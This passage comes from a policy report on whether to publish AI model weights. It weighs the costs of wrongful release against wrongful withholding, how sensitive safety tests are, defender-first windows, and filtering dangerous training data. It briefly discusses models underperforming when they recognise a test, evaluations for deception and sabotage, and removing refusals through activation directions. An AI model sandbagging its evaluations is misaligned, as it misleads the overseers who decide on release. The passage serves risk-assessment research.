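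This gap matters because o3 was close to being classified as High. It had beaten the expert score on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA. The classification of a similar model could therefore depend on one test and on a threshold that nobody outside the company has seen. Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect prove to be High is hard to refute with the published evidence.

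The comparison with other open models supports the release better because it doesn't depend on the hidden threshold. It shows that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already download, though it can't show that the capabilities already available were safe.

### The Inkling assessment

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published the weights of its model Inkling on 15 July 2026. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* reports that Inkling scored 41 on an index of general ability, compared with 24 for gpt-oss. That score made it the strongest American open model, but it trailed the best Chinese ones.

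Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the assessment, which began with the company's own tests on hacking and on biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological threats. These tests checked both what the model could explain and whether it could carry out tasks in realistic settings. The company also tested ordinary misuse, with prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. In each area, the results were similar to those of other open models.

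Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for deception, sabotage and signs that the model could recognise a test. Scale AI covered general misuse, and Handshake AI covered conversations with vulnerable users. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst the model could do. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

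Outsiders can check this conclusion less easily than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores for reasoning, coding and resistance to harmful prompts, but none for the tests of dangerous capability or for the versions with suppressed refusals. On one safety benchmark with adversarial prompts, Inkling scored 78% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 36%, but those scores are for the published models, whose refusals an attacker would suppress. The company also recommends adding filters around the model because Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play. Filters protect a business that builds a product on Inkling, but an attacker would not install them.

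Inkling accepts images, so it may also be useful in ways that gpt-oss was not. OpenAI pointed out that gpt-oss handles only text, which limits its use for laboratory work that depends on visual inspection. Thinking Machines Lab says it considered whether image input or the ease of adapting Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. It has not published scores, so nobody else can tell how much difference either made.

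### What a clean result is worth

Both companies published the weights after results they considered reassuring. The running example shows how good a test has to be to justify publishing. Before testing, the developer puts the probability of danger at 10%, so it should withhold the weights, at an expected loss of 4.5.

Suppose the developer has a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and the test would miss 10 of them. It would clear 720 of the 900 harmless ones. A model that passes therefore has a 10 in 730 chance of being dangerous, or 1.4%. This is below the release threshold of 4.8%, so the developer should publish it. A flagged model has a 33% chance of being dangerous, so the developer should withhold it.

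A developer that follows the test wrongly releases a model 1% of the time, at a cost of 100, and wrongly withholds one 18% of the time, at a cost of 5. Its expected cost is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, compared with 4.5 without the test. The test saves 2.6 on average, so the developer should pay at most that much for it.

Now suppose that the testers are less skilled and catch only half of the dangerous models. A clean result then leaves a 50 in 770 chance of danger, or 6.5%. The developer should withhold the weights whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. With the specificity fixed at 0.8, the results for different sensitivities are:

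| Sensitivity | Chance of danger after a clean result | Best decision after a clean result | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.4% | Publish | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 2.7% | Publish | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 4.0% | Publish | 3.9 |
| 0.64 | 4.8% | Either | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.5% | Withhold | 4.5 |

The break-even sensitivity is 0.64. It comes from a general expression for the value of a test in this example:

value = 4.5 × specificity − 10 × (1 − sensitivity)

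The 4.5 is the expected loss from withholding the model without a test, and the 10 is the expected loss from publishing it without one. If the expression is negative, the developer should ignore the test, which then has a value of zero. An extra percentage point of sensitivity is worth 0.1 and an extra percentage point of specificity is worth 0.045, so the developer should work on catching dangerous models first.

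Overestimating the test's sensitivity can be worse than having no test. If the developer believes the sensitivity is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, it publishes the weights after every clean result and has an expected loss of 5.9, which is higher than if it had skipped the test and withheld the weights.

A developer may also want to repeat the test after a flag. With the better test, a flag raises the odds of danger from 1 to 9 to 1 to 2. A clean result from a second, fully independent test divides those odds by 8, which brings them to 1 to 16, or a probability of 5.9%. That is still above the threshold, so one clean result after a flag is not enough to publish. Two would be enough, but only if the later testers don't share the weaknesses of the earlier ones.

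### How many clean trials a developer needs

The running example assumes that the developer knows the test's sensitivity. When a test consists of many separate prompts, Kaur shows how to calculate what a clean result is worth from the number of prompts. She assumes that a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to a share p of the prompts and that a "safe" one does so half as often. The chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ for the dangerous model and (1 − p/2)ⁿ for the safe one. A clean run multiplies the odds of danger by the ratio of these two chances. To justify a release, it has to satisfy:

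[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ ≤ 1 ÷ (loss ratio × prior odds)

At a loss ratio of 100 and even odds, the right-hand side is 0.01, which gives the figures of 915 and 92,097 mentioned earlier. The number also depends heavily on what "safe" means. A safe model in Kaur's calculation still gives harmful answers, only half as often. If the developer instead compares the dangerous model with one that never gives a harmful answer, it needs about half as many prompts:

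| Suspected harm rate | Loss ratio 100, even odds | The same, if a safe model never fails | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 459 | 159 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 4,603 | 1,596 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 46,050 | 15,969 |

The last column uses Kaur's definition of "safe" with the running example's loss ratio of 20 and prior odds of 1 to 9. This definition requires fewer prompts because the odds have to fall only by a factor of 2.2. A developer should choose its definition before testing, since it could otherwise pick whichever one its number of prompts happens to satisfy.

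These numbers hold only if the prompts are independent. Test authors often write many variants of the same question, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. If each question has 25 variants with a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 915 prompts carry about as much information as 269 independent ones.

Krueger's view that tests can show danger but not safety holds for rare failures, but Kaur's results show that it is too pessimistic about common ones. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of a clean run on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance rises to 59%, so a clean run is almost no evidence that the model is safe.

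For open weights, however, testers have to measure the harm rate on a version of the model without refusals. The harm rate is then the share of dangerous tasks that the model completes correctly, which may be high. The main uncertainty is whether the testers drew out the model's full capabilities, and testing more prompts does little to reduce it.

Skilled testers can provide far more evidence than a long list of prompts. Kaur considers a testing campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign divides the odds of danger by 9, and a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The campaign counts as a single trial even if the expert asks a hundred questions, because each question builds on the previous answers. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure divides the odds by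 only 1.5. Interpreting a failed campaign therefore requires knowing how often the testers succeed against safe models as well as dangerous ones.

Kaur recommends measuring the success rate against dangerous models with a *positive control*, a model that the testers know has the dangerous ability. She writes that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. A handful of controls would give only a rough estimate. If a test catches 9 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 55% to almost 100%. That range includes the break-even value of 64%, so the developer in the running example still couldn't be confident that its test was useful. Catching 18 out of 20 would raise the lower end to about 68%.

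### Why tests miss dangerous models

Testers who get less out of a model than attackers do will miss dangerous abilities. Wallace and colleagues list several ways this could have happened in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. The training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the testing tools were basic. OpenAI also did not try dividing the work among several AI agents, which had improved other researchers' results. It did try other training and sampling methods for hacking, but none added more than four percentage points, so the shortfall may have been modest.

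Outsiders usually can't judge how large the shortfall is. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several developers' published reports on chemical and biological tests and found that none gave a detailed list of elicitation conditions, such as the tools and instructions the testers gave the model. Without these details, readers can't estimate how sensitive the tests were.

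The testers may also have the wrong attacker in mind. Zhang argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, which makes the results hard to interpret or compare. OpenAI did state its assumptions, partly because METR asked it to, but METR notes that these assumptions excluded anyone with more resources. For example, a biology company might retrain the model heavily for its own research and then publish the improved weights, giving everyone a version that OpenAI had never tried to imitate.

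Some dangers appear only after the test, as agent software and fine-tuning methods improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions that attackers may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Testing only the open model would miss this harm, because it would come from the closed models. A developer can allow for later improvements by assuming a lower sensitivity than its testers measured, but it has little basis for deciding how much lower.

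A model may also perform worse when it detects a test. Kaur points out that a positive control doesn't reveal this problem if the control model behaves normally and the new one does not. The measured sensitivity would then be too high, and a clean result would be weaker evidence than calculated. Malicious fine-tuning probably helps, because it rewards the model for doing well on the dangerous tasks. It would help less if the model also underperformed during training, or if it underperformed on a skill that the testers hadn't trained.

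### Why tests flag harmless models

Tests can also overstate the danger, partly because of the same precautions. OpenAI's testers used the company's own training methods and expert data, which most attackers don't have, so a high score would not have shown that a novice could get the same results. The overstatement is smaller than it seems, because one capable group could publish its improved version for everyone. A faulty test can also raise scores, as the early version of ProtocolQA did.

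A more basic problem is that a model can answer questions about laboratory work without being much help to someone who is doing it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

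The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks represented the main steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless one. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, and assessed the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). Of those with the models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, though chance could explain the difference. People with the models also got further through almost all of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

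Participants had trouble getting correct answers to specialised questions, and the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask the right follow-up question, which a novice using the same model may be unable to do.

The trial is relevant to gpt-oss because o3 was among the models participants could use. o3 had outscored experts on most of OpenAI's biology tests, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored roughly as well as o3. A developer that treated those scores as proof of danger might have withheld a model that would have helped novices only a little.

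But the trial can't show that such models are harmless. So few people completed the core sequence that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true ratio were at the upper end, the models would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. The developer in the earlier example set its capability threshold at 15%, so this result would not have ruled out a model above it.

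The trial also ended in August 2025, and models have improved a lot since. Hong and colleagues say its result may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, because newer models built for biology make fewer errors and novices' ability to get help from AI will probably change. More practised users might have done better, since participants had only four hours of training in using the models and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real novice would face obstacles that the participants did not.

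Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group to complete the core sequence. At the rate they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubles the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that triples them. These percentages are the trial's sensitivity. If its specificity is 0.95, as a 5% significance level would imply, the break-even sensitivity in the running example is 0.57. A trial that detected no effect could therefore justify publishing a model that might triple novices' odds of success, but not one that might double them.

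## Choosing between release, delay and partial access

In the running example, a good test cuts the developer's expected loss from 4.5 to 1.9. That figure assumes the developer publishes the weights after a clean result and keeps the model to itself after a flag. It could instead host the model, give copies to selected people, wait for more evidence, publish a smaller model, or change the model so that attackers get less from it. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek's December 2026 policy says the company may delay the weights, publish a different version or limit particular abilities if it can't show a sufficient safety margin for one of its most capable models.

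### The options between publishing and withholding

Each option makes one of the two errors rarer or less costly, at a price:

| Option | Which error it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Makes a wrongful withholding less costly, because most users still get the model | Some users need privacy or full control of the model, and some misuse gets past the filters |
| Vetted access | Makes a wrongful withholding less costly for those admitted, such as auditors and security teams | Everyone else goes without, and a recipient may leak the weights |
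| Defender-first window | Makes a wrongful release less costly, because defenders repair some weaknesses first | Ordinary users wait, and the wait is wasted if defenders are slow |
| Later release | Makes both errors less likely, if evidence arrives in the meantime | Everyone loses the benefits of the waiting period |
| Smaller model | Makes withholding the large model less costly | Users get a weaker model, and more attackers can run it |
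| Weights with a dangerous ability reduced | Makes a wrongful release less likely | Defenders lose the ability too, and attackers may restore it |

Hosting a model can avoid much of the loss from keeping it private, and the developer doesn't have to find out whether the model is dangerous. Suppose that the 5 units in the running example are the loss from keeping a harmless model completely private, and that a hosted service would give users 60% of what they would otherwise miss. Hosting a harmless model instead of releasing its weights then loses 2 units. If a dangerous model would do 5 units of damage through the hosted service, the expected loss from hosting is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 units. That is about half the expected loss from keeping the model private and close to the 1.9 for testing.

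Seger and colleagues examined how far a developer could provide three benefits of open models without publishing weights: outside evaluation, faster progress, and wider control over AI. Their alternatives included staged release, access designed for particular research and auditing needs, secure collaborations, and democratic oversight of how companies develop and govern AI. They acknowledged that these methods also have shortcomings. Access for auditors can replace much of the value of open weights for evaluation if the auditors may retrain the model and examine its internal workings. Oversight is a weaker replacement for wider control, because customers of a hosted model still depend on a company that can cut off their access.

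Vetted access could also have given Hugging Face's investigators the looser filters they needed in July 2026. Commey suggests an emergency mode that identified responders could use for one case, with tamper-evident records, or an unpublished copy of the model for operators of critical infrastructure. The emergency mode would need protection against stolen credentials, since an attacker who had them would get the looser filters too.

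In a *staged release*, the developer widens access in steps and decides at each step whether to go further. Thinking Machines Lab proposes starting with monitored access for a small group, then widening it to the public, and perhaps eventually publishing the weights. Defenders use the early access to find and patch weaknesses, and selected safety researchers can study the model's internals. Such study of open models has shown, for example, that suppressing a single direction in a model's activations can remove its refusals.

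Hosted fine-tuning is a stage between ordinary hosted access and published weights. Customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's machines. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Fine-tuning also lets people who misuse a model get more out of it than they could with prompts alone, but the provider can still monitor customers and cut them off. Thinking Machines Lab sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this stage. The company has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

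A period of hosted access with little detected misuse is weak evidence that publishing the weights would be safe, because attackers who fear detection may wait for a copy they can run in private. The developer learns more about careless misusers and about what defenders can do with the model than about these attackers.

Some people who can't run a large model can run a smaller one. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor, while the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes of memory. A small hospital that can't run Kimi K3 loses little if Moonshot withholds its weights, as long as the hospital can get a good small model. An opportunistic attacker who can't run a large model also loses little if its weights are withheld, so a small model that kept a dangerous ability could add more to casual misuse than a large one.

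### What waiting is worth

A developer that publishes a model's weights today gives up the chance to decide later with better information. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice in 1974, using the development of natural land. A landowner can't restore a wild valley after building on it, but can wait and still build next year. Arrow and Fisher concluded that a decision maker, even one who doesn't mind risk, should reduce the expected benefits of an irreversible step by the value of the options it closes. The value of keeping a choice open is called *option value*.

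Option value can change the decision even when release looks safe enough. Suppose the prior in the running example were 3% instead of 10%. This is below the 4.8% release threshold, so a developer that had to decide today should publish, with an expected loss of 3. Now suppose it can wait six months, losing 1 of the 5 units if the model is harmless. If it learns by then whether release is dangerous, it makes no error afterwards and its expected loss is only 0.97. If it learns nothing, it publishes anyway, with an expected loss of 3.97. Waiting is therefore better if the developer is at least about 32% likely to learn the answer.

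With the original prior of 10%, the same wait has an expected cost of 0.9 if it settles the question. If it doesn't, the developer withholds the weights for good and its expected loss is the full 4.5. Let s be the chance that waiting settles the question:

expected cost of waiting = 0.9 × s + 4.5 × (1 − s)

This is lower than 1.9, the expected loss from deciding based on the test, only if s is at least 72%. If the wait added a loss of 2 units instead of 1, s would have to be at least 96%.

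The developer can also combine the two. It can wait first and run the test only if the question is still open. By then 4 of the 5 units are left to lose, so the test adds 1 + 0.18 × 4 = 1.72. Or it can test first, publish after a clean result, and wait only if the test flags the model. The expected costs are:

| Chance that waiting settles the question | Wait only | Wait, then test if necessary | Test, then wait only after a flag |
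|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.70 | 1.76 | 1.54 |
| 72% | 1.91 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 90% | 1.26 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

Waiting after the test flags a model is always better than relying on the test alone, because the developer would have withheld that model anyway and loses nothing by looking at it again. Waiting before the test is best only when the wait is very likely to be informative, because it also delays the many harmless models that would have passed.

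Waiting rarely settles much about whether a release is safe. The laboratory trial of 153 novices took eight weeks and still could not rule out that AI models more than double the share who complete the core procedure. A rival's release can settle more, because if another company publishes a comparable model during the wait, the developer's own release adds much less harm, whatever its tests found. A developer should therefore name the evidence it expects before it chooses to wait. If it can't name any, s is close to zero and waiting amounts to withholding the weights.

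### A head start for defenders

A delay can also reduce the harm itself if defenders use the time. In a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model immediately and the public gets it after a period τ. The window protects a defender only if they have working protection before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute.

Commey derives the chance of this from two rates per year. Defenders turn early access into working protection at a rate μ, and adversaries find a substitute at the rate λ introduced earlier. The probability density for a defender finishing at time t is μe^(−μt). The chance that the adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment from 0 to τ gives:

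chance that the window works = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that the defender would win a race with no time limit. The bracket is the chance that one of the two has finished before the public release.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average wait for a substitute | Window | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 3 months (λ = 4) | 1 year | 11% |
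| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 13 months (λ = 0.95) | 1 year | 70% |
| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 13 months (λ = 0.95) | 3 months | 42% |
| 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 4 months (λ = 3) | 1 year | 45% |
| 1 month (μ = 12) | 13 months (λ = 0.95) | 3 months | 89% |

In the first row, a longer window would not help, because even an unlimited window works only one time in nine. A three-month window with fast defenders does better than a year with slower ones. A developer may therefore gain more by helping recipients write and install patches than by postponing the public release.

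At the rates in the second row, a defender-first window of eleven days has a 7% chance of working. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after releasing the hosted model, but anyone could use the hosted model from the start, so defenders did not get access first.

The formula describes one typical defender. It leaves out patches that don't work, recipients who leak the model, and how many systems the recipients protect. If recipients run half of the exposed systems, a 70% chance of success means about 35% of all exposed systems get protection in time.

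Delaying release also suits software better than biology. If a defence against a new pathogen takes five years on average to develop and distribute, and adversaries find a substitute for the model at a rate of 0.95 per year, a one-year delay would work only 12% of the time. In biology, a developer would therefore have to justify a delay mainly by the evidence it might produce.

### The race between patch and exploit

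Commey's formula treats a defence as a single step. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) divides it into several, which shows why giving both sides the same model can leave defenders no better off. In the paper's game, a laboratory first decides how many weeks the defender has a new model before the attacker gets it. The two sides then race over a few software flaws, and each can attempt one step a week.

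The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, though it can also work backwards from a patch the defender has shipped. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users then take about nine weeks to install it everywhere, based on the software industry's average repair time of 63 days.

A better model raises the chance of completing a step in a given week. For Claude Opus 4.6, Landolt and colleagues put the weekly chance of building an exploit at 14% and of writing a patch at 24%. For Mythos Preview, the closed model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, the figures are 26% and 31%. The average wait for a step is 1 divided by its weekly chance. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives these averages:

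| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

When both sides get the new model, the attacker's lead doubles, because the model improved most at building exploits and doesn't make users install patches faster. If only the defender gets it, the defender takes the lead.

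With two flaws, the best choice in the game was to give the defender the model 24 weeks early. This made attacks about a fifth less frequent than releasing the model to both sides at once. Landolt and colleagues then randomly varied the weekly chances within their margins of uncertainty, for four successive pairs of models. Giving the defender early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws.

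These percentages depend on weak inputs. The weekly chances are estimates that the language model GPT-5.1 made from benchmark results while playing five different experts. Nobody had data on what a week of delay costs a laboratory, so Landolt and colleagues chose a value from a range in which an early period of intermediate length is optimal. An early period remained the best choice at every cost they examined, but its length varied. They say the model doesn't give a precise duration.

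In the game, the attacker also can't get a comparable model elsewhere during the window. At Commey's rate of 0.95 a year, the chance that adversaries find a substitute within 168 days is about 35%, and at a rate of 3 a year it is about 75%. A long window is much less attractive when adversaries may find a substitute that soon. The game does suit open weights better than hosted models in one respect, because the attacker gets the model's full ability, without filters, on the day of public release.

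There is some evidence that defenders can use early access. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before any public release of the model, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. This shows that a well-staffed software maker can act quickly, but not how many of those flaws attackers would have found, or whether a volunteer who maintains a small program could have done the same.

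### Safeguards that users can remove

When the window ends, the developer can publish weights that refuse harmful requests or weights with few restrictions. A refusal may be enough to make an opportunist give up, even though anyone can strip refusals out. Refusals don't stop a skilled attacker, and Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries get the same benefit from either version.

Safeguards also hinder legitimate work, so their net benefit is the damage they prevent minus the value of the useful work they block. Commey assumes, for illustration, that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. Suppose that, with an unrestricted model, opportunists would do $20 million of damage a year and defenders would prevent $60 million. Safeguards would then avoid $12.4 million of damage and lose $7.8 million of protection, for a net gain of $4.6 million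 a year. They would do more harm than good if they deterred less than 39% of the misuse.

Neither percentage comes from a measurement. The deterrent is probably weaker for popular models, because opportunists can download a version with the refusals already removed. Finding and running one still takes some effort, and the defaults still apply to people who use the model through an ordinary app. A developer could estimate the deterrent effect from how many casual users give up after a refusal, and should separately measure how much refusals obstruct legitimate users.

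### Four policies compared

Commey simulates four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by the release of weights with safeguards, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. The simulation adds up benefits, misuse, the gap between attackers and defenders, and irreversible losses.

With Commey's starting values, the window scores highest, at −1.067, just ahead of immediate release with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. All the scores are negative because they include harm that occurs under every policy, so only the differences matter. The best window lasts 1.72 years, near the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, and he warns against treating it as a recommendation. The Oracle's Gambit arrived at a window of 24 weeks. The two models make different assumptions about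 costs and about the attacker's other options, and neither has the data to settle how long the window should last.

Commey then varied thirteen inputs at once, in 2,048 combinations, and counted how often each policy came out best. He repeated this with wider and narrower ranges for the inputs:

| Policy | Best in the main ranges | Best in the wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
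| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate release, minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These are shares of the combinations Commey chose to examine, not probabilities that a policy is right. With the narrower ranges, controlled access wins in only 7.7% of combinations, so its share changes by a factor of four depending on which ranges the analyst considers plausible. This is partly because the wider ranges include cases where open weights bring no more benefit than hosted access, which favour control. Advocates of either side could therefore quote a favourable figure from the same model.

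The direction of the effects is more useful than the shares. In the main ranges, controlled access is the best option in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. Its share drops from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of openness grow, and from 25.3% to 12.9% as adversaries get faster at finding substitutes. Safeguarded release rises from 26.8% to 60.4% as many independent defenders become more productive. A developer should therefore put at least as much effort into estimating casual misuse and lost benefits as into estimating how soon a rival will catch up.

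In 118 of its 642 wins, the window beats the next-best policy by less than 0.01, compared with a typical margin of 0.227. When adversaries find substitutes quickly, a window of a few days can score almost the same in the simulation as one of nearly two years. The developer then has little reason to argue about the length, and could choose a short window because it is simpler to run.

### Publishing a model with less dangerous ability

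All four of Commey's policies use the same model, but a developer can also change the model before publishing it, most directly by filtering dangerous material out of its training data. Someone who later removes the model's refusals can't recover knowledge it never had.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, tested the filtering of training data with material related to biological threats. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on filtered text. The filtered models did worse on questions about such threats and as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of text that had been removed, much more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Thinking Machines Lab cites this work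 and a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues as early evidence for filtering, but calls the matter an open research question.

Filtering suits biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions work. A model gets these from specific documents and can't easily deduce them. Thinking Machines Lab says filtering might still fail because a model that reasons well enough might work out what the developer removed, and because there may be no clear line between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge.

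Both problems are worse for hacking. A model that can repair a program can often also find ways to break it, and a developer can't remove programming from the training data without ruining the model for most of its users. Hacking material is also harder to find in the training data. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot discovered cyber content and tasks about finding flaws had become part of its later training data and of its reinforcement learning exercises, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

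Moonshot removed this material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 with a plan to publish the weights by 4 November. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes. Nobody has independently verified the scores. According to The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

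Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber ability, which is a loose limit if the frontier includes closed models that attackers can't freely use. In the running example, filtering would have to cut the probability of danger from 10% to below 4.8% before the developer could publish without a test. A fall of 9.5 points on one benchmark is not enough to show a reduction of that size. The developer would also need to test how much of the lost ability malicious fine-tuning restores.

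Tencent released its open model Hy4 on 4 November 2026. The company said it had limited the cybersecurity material in training to "defensive" content and removed texts on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Many security teams routinely do penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Removing these texts makes the model less useful to those teams as well as to attackers.

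Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba also reduced the offensive ability of its flagship Qwen model, but withheld the full version's weights. Qwen therefore combines hosted access with reduced ability. If the reduction works, it weakens the case for withholding the weights. Customers who wanted to run the model themselves cannot, and the hosted version available to them has less offensive ability.

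Safety may not have been the companies' only motive. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it might restrict or ban, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). The draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, so a model that is worse at hacking would be easier to sell abroad. But Moonshot announced its model about a week later, too soon for the published draft to have prompted changes to months of training. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no existing method can eliminate a model's risk.

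## Writing the release rule

A developer that has estimated the harm from each type of error, chosen its tests and listed its options can still revise any of these when it sees an inconvenient result. Committing to a written rule before testing makes this harder. If the developer publishes the rule, outsiders can also check whether the developer followed it.

### What a usable rule contains

The rule has to name a comparison, the tests, a threshold with its margin, a channel for each result, a default for unclear evidence, and a deadline. One of the dangers discussed earlier was that a model helps novices complete a hazardous laboratory procedure. With the numbers from that example, the rule could look like this:

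- Comparison: novices who have only a search engine, of whom 5% succeed.
- Test: 60 novices use a version of the model that the developer has fine-tuned to help with the procedure as much as possible.
- Threshold and margin: 15%, less 6.5 percentage points for chance variation, which leaves 8.5%.
- Channel: publish the weights if at most 5 of the 60 novices succeed, host the model if 6 to 8 succeed, and keep it private if 9 or more do.
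- Default: host the model if the trial breaks down or the testers can't agree on the result.
- Deadline: decide within 30 days of the trial, and look at the decision again after six months or when somebody publishes a comparable open model.

Comparing a model with a search engine keeps the baseline fixed, so a series of small steps can't raise it. A developer that instead compares its model with the best open one has to choose a date for the comparison, since rivals may publish new models during the tests, as happened with gpt-oss. It may have good reason to take those models into account, but it should decide beforehand whether it will.

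The test also needs a stated amount of effort, such as a fine-tuning budget. Otherwise a team that wants to publish can stop improving the dangerous version while its scores still look acceptable. Without the deadline, the weights would stay private whenever a committee couldn't agree, even though nobody had decided to withhold them.

### What happens when the evidence is unclear

Tests are often inconclusive, as the laboratory trial with 153 novices was. Whether the rule defaults to releasing or withholding the weights in such cases largely determines which error is more likely.

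Suppose a developer applies the same rule to 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous to publish, and its tests can come out clean, unclear or flagged. The losses are those of the running example: 100 for publishing a dangerous model, 5 for keeping a harmless one private, 2 for hosting a harmless model and 5 for hosting a dangerous one.

| Test result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Cost of publishing them all | Cost of hosting them all | Cost of keeping them all private |
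|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 540 | 1,000 | 1,130 | 2,700 |
| Unclear | 30 | 270 | 3,000 | 690 | 1,350 |
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 6,000 | 480 | 450 |

Under the rule "publish unless the tests show danger", the developer publishes the clean and unclear models. It makes 40 wrongful releases and 90 wrongful withholdings, for a total loss of 4,450. Under the rule "withhold unless the tests show safety", it publishes only the clean models. It makes 10 wrongful releases and 360 wrongful withholdings, for a total loss of 2,800. Both rules use the same tests, but the second leads to a quarter as many wrongful releases and four times as many wrongful withholdings.

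With these losses, testing the models and publishing the unclear cases is barely better than keeping all 1,000 models private without testing, which would produce a loss of 4,500. Publishing the unclear cases would be better than withholding them only if a wrongful release were less than nine times as bad as a wrongful withholding, because the unclear group has nine harmless models for each dangerous one.

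Hosting the model after an unclear result gives a total of 2,140, lower than either publishing it or keeping it private. The best rule in this example is therefore to publish after a clean result, host after an unclear one and keep the model private after a flag. The choice after a flag is close, and hosting would be better there too if the hosting service were slightly safer.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

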